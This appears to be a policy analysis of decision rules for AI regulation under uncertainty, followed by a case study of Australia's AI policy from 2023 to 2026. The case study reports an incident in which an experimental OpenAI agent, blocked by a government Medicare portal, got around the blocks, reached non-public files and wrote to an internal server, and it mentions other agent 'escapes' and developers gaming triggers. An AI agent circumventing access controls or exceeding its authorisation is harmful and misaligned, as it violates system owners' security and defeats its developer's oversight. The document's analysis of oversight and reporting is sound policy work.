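A ministry could exploit the regret rule by adding an option that nobody would choose. If it added a total ban to the table, with payoffs of −200, −50 and −20, none of the three rules would select the ban, but the best available payoff in a disaster would rise from −150 to −20. The largest regret would then be 180 for reporting and 130 for licensing, so an official who minimises regret would switch to licensing. A reviewer should check whether the result holds when the analyst removes the options that nobody would choose.

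### When avoiding the worst case is reasonable

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the Harvard law professor Sunstein (2024) examines when regulators should adopt the best-worst-case rule. He starts with the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule suited situations where nobody can assign reliable probabilities, people care little about what they might gain by taking the risk, and the risky choice could lead to an outcome they can hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic.

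Gardiner imagines a choice between two gambles. One ends with either $100 or being shot, and the other ends with either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds should take the second, since she gives up at most $50 to avoid the risk of being shot.

Policy choices seldom look like this, because precaution is often expensive. Sunstein imagines a society that faces perhaps 20 catastrophes of unknown probability, and other very bad harms that have up to a 90% chance of happening. If it spends everything on eliminating one catastrophe, it can do nothing about the harms that will probably occur.

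Precaution can also mean giving up large benefits. In another of Sunstein's examples, a new technology would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst, compared with a ban. The rule of choosing the option with the best worst case requires the ban, even though $10 million is a small loss for a country. Sunstein expects that eliminating every worst case from AI would sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

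A precaution may also create uncertain risks of its own. If licensing drove developers to a country with no safety rules, the worst case might be as bad with licensing as without it. An analyst who enters −150 for licensing has to consider that possibility before relying on the figure.

Many economists object more generally that the rule suits only people with infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes probabilities that nobody has under true uncertainty. He accepts a version of the objection when officials know the range of probabilities. If they know that the chance of a terrible outcome lies between 0.02% and 0.05%, a strict best-worst-case rule could still require them to pay almost anything to remove that risk.

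He also does not think officials can avoid the problem by treating every scenario as equally likely. In the table, that would raise the chance of disaster to one in three only because the analyst listed three scenarios. If she split the benign scenario in two, the chance would fall to one in four.

Sunstein would instead ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternative, and what people lose by avoiding it. Compared with reporting, licensing reduces the loss in a disaster by 50 but adds 90 to the loss if AI turns out to be benign, so the case for it is weak. If licensing reduced the loss in a disaster by 190, to 10, and still added 90 if AI were benign, the case for it would be much stronger, and the regret rule would select it too.

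In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein called the maximin rule generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", but allowed exceptions, including cases where probabilities are unknown. Four years later he considered pure uncertainty rare, but concluded that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability if waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He also notes that earlier writers applied the rule to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, examples that now look "badly out of date". Officials who apply it to AI could make the same mistake.

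### Counting the best case as well

People treat unknown odds differently from known ones. In a classic experiment, one urn holds equal numbers of red and blue balls and another holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they need to draw. This is inconsistent, because if they think the second urn has too few red balls, they should want to bet on blue there. Farber defends the instinct outside the laboratory, because if two models of a danger give completely different answers, people probably don't understand the danger, and the truth may differ from both.

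He suggests a rule that reflects this caution without considering only the worst case. The decision-maker gives the worst case a weight *α* between 0 and 1, gives the best case the remaining weight, and chooses the policy with the highest score:

score = *α* × worst payoff + (1 − *α*) × best payoff

In the table, having no rule scores highest if *α* is below about 0.09, licensing if *α* is above about 0.62, and reporting if it is in between. With equal weights, the scores are −100 for no rule, −55 for reporting and −70 for licensing.

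Farber likes this method because it needs only simple arithmetic and leaves the value judgement to elected or appointed officials. They decide which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider, and how pessimistic to be. But the score ignores everything between those extremes, so a lobbyist who gets an unrealistic best case included can change the result as easily as a campaigner with an unrealistic worst case.

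### Policies that hold up in many futures

Analysts can also look for a policy that does tolerably well in many different futures, instead of looking for the best policy. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes a method for this that Lempert and his colleagues developed at RAND. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends the method when the future is too uncertain for analysis based on prediction.

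The analyst runs a computer model under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions and records how each policy performs. She then searches the results for the conditions in which a promising policy fails, changes the policy to deal with them, and runs the model again. Finally, she shows officials which weaknesses remain.

Suppose she finds that incident reporting does badly whenever the regulator receives alarming reports but has no power to act on them. She adds a power to halt a model temporarily, and the payoffs become 88, 20 and −160. The new policy is not the best in the benign or disastrous scenario, but it is never more than 12 behind the best. This method produced a better option, whereas the decision rules could only rank those already in the table.

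In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) examine whether people should aim for policies that are good enough across many futures. An analyst who prefers a policy because it works in 900 of 1,000 futures may be treating those futures as equally likely, which brings back the probabilities she was trying to avoid. It also isn't obvious why she should settle for a good-enough policy if she can identify a better one.

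*Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series of articles for AI governance researchers, proposes applying such simulations to AI policy. The computer model would have to represent how developers, attackers and regulators behave, but nobody has much evidence about how they would behave in a disaster. Running the model thousands of times would not correct for anything important it left out.

### What waiting is worth

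When officials expect to learn more soon, they may do better to wait. Suppose a licensing system costs $10 billion to set up, and a one-year study will show whether the models are dangerous. Licensing now wastes $10 billion if the models turn out to be safe, while waiting exposes the public to a year of preventable harm if they turn out to be dangerous. An official who minimises regret should wait if that harm would be less than $10 billion, and she can decide this without estimating how likely the models are to be dangerous.

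The calculation assumes that the study succeeds and that a later rule can still prevent the remaining harm. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how companies adopt AI, cautions that waiting is a real option only if the possible loss is limited and there is still a meaningful decision to make later. An epidemic or the release of a dangerous open-weight model might meet neither condition.

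Economists who model climate policy study the same choice between acting early and waiting to learn more. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action. Under realistic assumptions about the climate, irreversible damage usually outweighs the benefit of waiting. No comparable evidence exists for AI, but the comparison shows officials what to estimate: how soon they will learn something useful, and how much permanent damage could happen first.

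Delaying a rule is different from delaying the technology, which people can continue to adopt in the meantime. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, a paper by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman, finds that society should adopt a risky technology gradually if it learns about the dangers over time. For harms that people discover only by using AI, Gans (2024) sees a case for faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it, because it reveals problems sooner.

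*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a regulator caps how far a developer may scale up a technology in each period, and changes the cap as it learns more. The developer may want to go too fast because it bears less of the harm than society does or keeps more of the gains. If it goes more slowly than the cap allows, the regulator has no reason to object. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the developer privately knows. But the regulator still starts with a probability that the technology is harmful, so the proof does not resolve cases where no such probability can be defended.

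The draft SAFE AI Act, a current proposal in Congress, contains something similar. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require limits on how fast a developer's models gain capabilities.

### Rules that leave room to learn

A government can gather information before it sets standards. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports. The revised version still sets no binding federal safety standards.

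The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations told Senate leaders that transparency would keep falling short without such standards. Their objection is strong where a report would reveal a danger that nobody has the power to stop, but weaker where officials don't yet know what a sensible standard would require.

Fixed review dates make legislators reconsider a decision even if nobody campaigns for a change. The draft Great American AI Act, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* analyses, would override state laws on AI model development for three years, after which the states would regain their power unless Congress acted again. California reviews its definitions every year, which suits a fast-moving technology better.

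Officials can also prefer measures they can undo. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a "targeted emergency authority" in the SAFE AI Act to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. A government can lift an emergency order as soon as a developer fixes the problem. A licensing system like the one in Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is harder to dismantle once companies and officials have organised their work around it.

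A preference for reversibility can also favour the stricter rule, because a government can lift a temporary ban on publishing a model's weights but cannot undo their publication.

Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act's emergency power would take effect almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take 18 months. A government that plans to learn more before acting should count that delay as part of its wait.

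### Triggers that come too late

Legislators can decide in advance what test result or incident will bring stricter rules into force. This spares them from arguing about the threshold during a crisis, when companies and campaigners will be lobbying over it.

Anthropic has proposed a trigger of this kind in a draft bill it showed to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it.

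The word "imminent" could delay this trigger until it is too late. A model might greatly shorten the work of making a pathogen even if no known group is close to an attack. By the time officials could show that an attack was imminent, the attackers might already have the help they needed. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

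A strict test protects companies from arbitrary orders, and Anthropic had reason to want that protection after the government forced it to withdraw two models in June. The company has also called the proposals "sensible policies". The Australian adviser Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, credits the company for a test that a court could enforce, but warns that regulated companies tend to set standards they can meet.

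Developers can game a trigger too, for instance by stopping just short of a computing threshold. If a company chooses and pays its own evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient even when its fee doesn't depend on the result. A trigger based on incidents can discourage a company from looking for them. Legislators can reduce these problems by using several triggers, so that a developer who avoids the computing threshold may still meet one based on test results.

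Someone also has to be able to measure whether a model has crossed the threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that a proposed pre-release check would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with new models.

The trigger has to allow for the time officials need to respond. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, scores rise by five points a month, and the regulator needs four months to act. With a trigger at 80, the regulator would act only once scores had reached 100, so the legislature should set it at 60. An early trigger will cause more false alarms, which is a good reason for it to require extra testing or a short pause in release rather than a permanent ban.

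## Australia's decision from 2023 to 2026

Australia's government has changed its position twice on whether AI needs new law. In 2024 it held that existing law was unfit to regulate AI and proposed ten mandatory rules. In December 2025 it set those rules aside and relied on existing law. In 2026 it promised legislation again, first on AI in general and then on the developers of the most advanced models. It had not introduced a bill by early December 2026.

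### The ten guardrails

In June 2023 the industry department asked the public how Australia should regulate AI. It received about 500 submissions from companies, academics, campaigners and others. Respondents warned of dangers ranging from biased decisions to the unpredictability of the most powerful models, and pointed to at least ten areas of legislation that might need amending. The department also took advice from a temporary group of 12 experts.

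The government published its conclusion in September 2024. It wrote that the consultations had shown the regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. It proposed ten "guardrails", which would require organisations to set up a compliance process, manage risks, protect their systems and data, test and keep monitoring their models, and make sure that people could intervene. Organisations would also have to tell users when they were dealing with AI, let people challenge results that affected them, share information with other companies in the supply chain, and keep records. They would have to show through a formal assessment that they had done all this.

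The guardrails would have applied to high-risk uses, such as hiring, and to every general-purpose model, because nobody can foresee all the uses of such a model. The department offered three ways to enact them: amending each sector's laws, passing a framework law that other statutes would draw on, or passing a single AI Act for the whole economy.

The department based its finding mainly on what people had told it, and most people who write to a consultation on AI safety want something done about it. The department had not finished checking existing laws one by one. If that check had found existing duties adequate, the department should have changed its answer.

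Two months later, a Senate committee supported the strongest option. Its *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) recommends a dedicated, economy-wide law on high-risk AI, with a list of high-risk uses that explicitly includes general-purpose models. In their *Dissenting report*, opposition members McGrath and Reynolds called AI governance one of the century's greatest policy challenges, but wanted a framework that would protect security and democratic institutions without giving up the opportunities AI offers.

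### The Productivity Commission's advice to pause

In December 2024 the Treasurer asked the Productivity Commission how to make the economy more productive. The government won re-election in May 2025, and the minister who had proposed the guardrails left the cabinet. In its interim report that August, the Commission advised the government to pause work on the guardrails until agencies had reviewed existing law for gaps. It also estimated that AI would add about A$116 billion to economic activity over the next decade.

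The Commission started from a projection that AI would raise multifactor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by 2.3% over ten years. Companies would also invest more as capital became more productive, so output per hour of work would rise by more, about 4.3%. Australia's yearly output was about A$2.7 trillion, and 4.3% of that is A$116 billion. The A$116 billion figure therefore seems to be the increase in yearly output by the end of the decade, rather than the total gain over ten years. The Commission acknowledged considerable uncertainty.

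The A$116 billion estimate measures the value of AI, not the cost of regulating it, though people quoted it as the amount the guardrails put at risk. If the guardrails had slowed adoption enough to lose 1% of the gain, they would have cost about A$1.2 billion a year by the end of the decade, or A$11.6 billion if they had lost 10%. The Commission did not estimate which figure was closer, and it did not subtract the harm that AI might do.

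Unlike the 2024 proposals, its advice specified what evidence would change the answer. If the reviews found harms that neither existing law nor amendments could address, the government could legislate. But the advice set no deadline for the agencies and relied on them to review the laws they already administered. No agency was responsible for examining what would happen if a developer lost control of a model.

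### The National AI Plan and the reply to the Senate

The government published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the plan relies on voluntary guidance and targeted amendments to existing laws instead of one comprehensive framework. Under the plan, a new AI Safety Institute with A$29.9 million in funding is to test models and watch for emerging risks.

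In 2024 ministers found the law inadequate before anyone had finished checking it. They again decided too early in 2025, when they chose to rely on the law although the Commission knew of only three completed reviews. The plan named no test result or incident that would make the government reconsider.

The government formally replied to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, 16 months after the committee reported, although the Senate expects replies within three months. The Australian Government (2026) compared AI to other general-purpose technologies such as electricity. That comparison doesn't favour either side, since Australia has relied on general law for much of what people do with electricity but also licenses electricians and sets safety standards for wiring and appliances.

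### The case for holding back

There were better arguments for Australia's restraint in 2025 than the A$116 billion figure. The guardrails would have covered every general-purpose model, so a university's small experimental model could have faced the same ten duties as the most capable model in the world. Most of the organisations affected would have had little to do with the dangers that worried specialists most.

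Amending the law to address a specific harm had also recently worked. In 2024 Parliament took less than three months to pass a law against sharing sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent. Officials knew who suffered the harm, who caused it and where the old offence fell short, so they did not need to define "high-risk AI" first.

Australia also produces less than 2% of the world's economic output and imports most of its AI, so a foreign developer might delay a product there to avoid demanding local rules. By waiting, the government could see how the EU's rules worked, and the EU was proposing to postpone those on high-risk AI.

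These arguments are strong against the guardrails as drafted, but much weaker against a short list of duties for a few large developers, which would not have applied to the university. Waiting is also useful only if someone collects information in the meantime. Australia did not require developers to report dangerous incidents, so the government depended on companies to report them voluntarily. The government also had a warning about the danger that materialised, because in 2025 the experts in the AI Legislation Stress Test had assessed agents that exceed their authority.

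### The change of course in July 2026

On 15 July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised national AI standards backed by legislation. Baker McKenzie calls the speech a significant shift. Operators of large data centres would have to pay for new power supplies and limit their water use, and artists would get more control over the use of their work to train AI. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would coordinate the design of the standards.

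Five days later the government listed its priorities for consumer safety. They included a "digital duty of care", which would require AI companies to design safe products, and a second round of privacy reform. The government also planned to improve safety at work, regulate automated decisions by federal agencies, and review whether consumer law was adequate for AI agents that shop and prices based on surveillance of the customer.

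The law had hardly changed since December, and the government did not announce the result of a new gap analysis. Mainly, the government's goals had changed. A gap can appear when ministers decide that water use or unpaid training data now matters. This is a legitimate reason to legislate, but the decision is political, and more economic modelling would not have settled it.

The July announcements dealt mostly with data centres, creators, workers and consumers. They contained little on the dangers specific to the most capable models.

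### The Medicare portal

When Albanese spoke, an OpenAI agent had already entered an Australian government website without permission, but neither he nor OpenAI knew about it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service |
| 15 July | Albanese promises national AI standards |
| August | OpenAI becomes aware of the incident |
| 20 August | Parliament appoints a Joint Select Committee on AI |
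| 10 September | OpenAI notifies the government through a public mailbox |
| 15 September | Services Australia, which runs the portal, tells the national cyber security centre |
| 24 September | The government publishes terms of reference for a rapid review |
| 12 October | The committee sends its early advice |
| 10 November | The government publishes the review's recommendations and proposes duties for developers |

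EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) gives the fullest account of the incident. The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI used for internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public products. It was researching how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria. When the site blocked it, the agent got around the blocks, reached public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI said it had not authorised these actions.

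The damage was small. Albanese said the agent was not believed to have obtained personal information, and his deputy, Richard Marles, said the data was aggregated and later became public. Bot Mutiny, a news site that follows AI incidents, reported that the agent also got into three other systems (*Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026).

The incident was public by 24 September, when The Nightly's *‘Science fiction’: Experts warn AI regulation ‘urgent’* (2026) described the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* presents the November proposals as the government's response to the incident. That is fair for the duties on developers, but the government had returned to legislation eight weeks before it heard from OpenAI. The incident probably affected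 what the new law would cover more than whether there would be one. Its effect on the law's coverage is also hard to isolate, because other companies had disclosed similar escapes in the same months, and The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) links the announcement to unease about all of them.

The most useful evidence from the incident is that the government took 84 days to find out about it. The agency that ran the portal learned of the intrusion from the company whose agent had caused it. Its report took another five days to get from a public mailbox to the national cyber security centre.

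### What the rapid review found wanting

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led the review. Its *Terms of Reference* covered reporting requirements, the government's own arrangements for handling incidents, AI companies' duties to share information, and the security of government systems. They also covered whether "current offences, liabilities, penalties and enforcement mechanisms" were sufficient to deter such incidents. The review was a gap analysis of one narrow harm and treated enforcement as a separate question.

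The government published 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but it did not publish the findings. Nobody outside government can therefore see which offences the reviewers tested against the facts of the incident, or why they thought a power was too weak. Three of the recommendations that Bot Mutiny quotes indicate where the reviewers saw problems.

Under Recommendation 3, the government would consider mandatory reporting, within a time limit, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents. Australian law already required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, many businesses to report ransom payments, and organisations that hold personal information to report serious breaches of it. These duties mostly fall on the victim of an attack. None of them plainly required a developer to report that its own agent had broken into somebody else's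 system. A table of existing laws with a row for each of these duties would have shown this before June.

Recommendation 4 addresses companies' reluctance to disclose incidents and near misses. It proposes protections for those who do, modelled on Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict how agencies may use information that cyberattack victims give them.

Under Australia's Criminal Code, a person who causes unauthorised access to restricted data commits an offence only if they intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. A developer whose agent acts against the developer's wishes will usually lack that intention. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Recommendation 8 of the review asks the Attorney-General's Department to explore criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation,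 a new offence of failing to prevent harm, or both. The new offence would apply if a model did something harmful that its developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent.

Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reports that such an offence would be the first in the world. Under a similar Australian offence in force since 2024, a company is guilty if an employee or agent bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. But that offence relies on a person doing something that is already a crime. A model can't commit a crime, so Parliament would have to define the harmful conduct from scratch.

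The AI researcher Toby Walsh argues that the people who run AI companies need to face criminal liability, because the companies are too rich for fines to hurt them. But fear of prosecution can make a company slower to report. Recommendations 4 and 8 are in tension, and the government will have to decide how far a company that reports itself can still be prosecuted.

Accepting these recommendations commits the government to very little, because it would only have to "consider" reporting duties and "explore" offences, and it could do both without changing anything.

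Other recommendations need no new law. Under them, agencies would make fewer of their systems reachable from the internet, strengthen basic defences and train their staff. Those responsible for national crisis plans would report by the end of 2026 on how AI affects the hazards they plan for. More money and attention could have achieved most of this, and these measures might have stopped the agent at the portal.

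The choice of reviewers was also imperfect. Services Australia took part in a review of an intrusion into its own systems, so it had knowledge that nobody else had, but also a reason to dwell on OpenAI's failings. The terms of reference did not list the Attorney-General's Department or the police, the two bodies that know most about offences, as participants. That may be why the review referred the question of offences to them.

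### The duties proposed in November

On the day it published the recommendations, the government proposed a regulator that could impose significant penalties on *frontier AI* companies, meaning developers of the most advanced models. The government was considering six duties, which Bot Mutiny lists. The June incident is a convenient way to test these duties.

| Proposed duty | What it might have changed in June |
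|---|---|
| Maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment | Could have stopped the agent, or revealed the intrusion sooner |
| Identify and manage serious risks | Useful only if OpenAI had foreseen that a research task could end in a break-in |
| Notify the government rapidly of incidents | Notice in August instead of September |
| Allow independent evaluation of models | Useful only if evaluators could test unreleased models |
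| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | Little, unless the framework covered internal experiments |
| Respond to updated standards and rules | Nothing, because there were none |

The first duty, to monitor, matters most because the duty to notify depends on it. A company can report only what it knows, and OpenAI did not know about the incident until August. Even if it had reported the incident on the day it found out, the government would have learned of it six to eleven weeks after 18 June.

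The proposal would cover every stage of development, so it would also avoid the problem with the EU's research exemption, which may leave escapes during testing outside the AI Act. But Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) describes the standards as applying to frontier companies that operate in Australia. This leaves a gap, because an agent can enter an Australian website from anywhere, and its developer may have no customers, staff or assets in the country.

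Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws. The government should answer that question before it drafts them, because a law prompted by an incident should at least cover it.

The abandoned guardrails would probably not have prevented the incident, though critics of the 2025 plan could say it proved them right. The guardrails were meant for AI that organisations supplied or used in Australia, and the agent was an unreleased model in a foreign company's internal experiment. None of the ten required organisations to report incidents to the government. Those on testing and security might have made OpenAI more careful in general, though the EU's stricter law had not kept the company's agents contained. Advocates of restraint can claim that waiting led to a narrower and better-targeted proposal, while their opponents can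 answer that ministers learned what to target only because a company chose to tell them.

Sources disagree about when a bill is due. In the summer, Baker McKenzie expected legislation for the national standards in early 2027. Reuters, cited by Bot Mutiny, reported on 10 November that the new duties would form part of AI legislation planned for 2027. Ten days later, EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reported that the government had not set a timetable or the size of the penalties, and would consult further before drafting. The government therefore intends to introduce a bill in 2027 but has not committed to a date.

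### The Joint Select Committee

In August, Parliament had given its new committee about three months to cover a very wide remit, including productivity, copyright, national security and the adequacy of existing law. The committee sent its first advice early, in a letter, because of the Medicare incident. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the letter proposed placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also proposed letting companies train new models in Australia only if they give security agencies early access to them.

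An expert inside OpenAI might have heard about the intrusion in August. The condition on training is weaker because a company can avoid it by training its models elsewhere.

The letter immediately drew an accusation that the government had vetted it, and one senator worried about interference, according to The Queenslander's *'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted* (2026). If ministers influenced the letter's advice, it is weaker evidence for the measures they announced four weeks later.

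The committee published its final report by 24 November, ahead of its 30 November deadline. The report made more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The committee supported an AI safety regulator, a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, and payment for creators whose work trains models. It also wanted employers to consult their workers before introducing AI. According to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*, it favoured building the country's capacity to train advanced models, with conditions on the companies that do so. Albanese had already announced the regulator, as the committee noted, so its support came too late to be a separate reason for his decision.

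The reporting duty has the broadest support of any proposal. The review recommended considering it, the committee wanted outsiders to report incidents, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that his company would support a mandatory framework. OpenAI gains some goodwill by supporting a rule that is coming anyway, but it would also have to follow that rule.

Kwon also told the committee that OpenAI had already added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. If the government assesses its bill properly, it will include that monitoring in the baseline, along with what the EU, California and New York already require of the same companies. Officials will also need to find out whether companies would keep such monitoring without a law, since OpenAI introduced it after an embarrassing incident and could remove it once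 attention fades.
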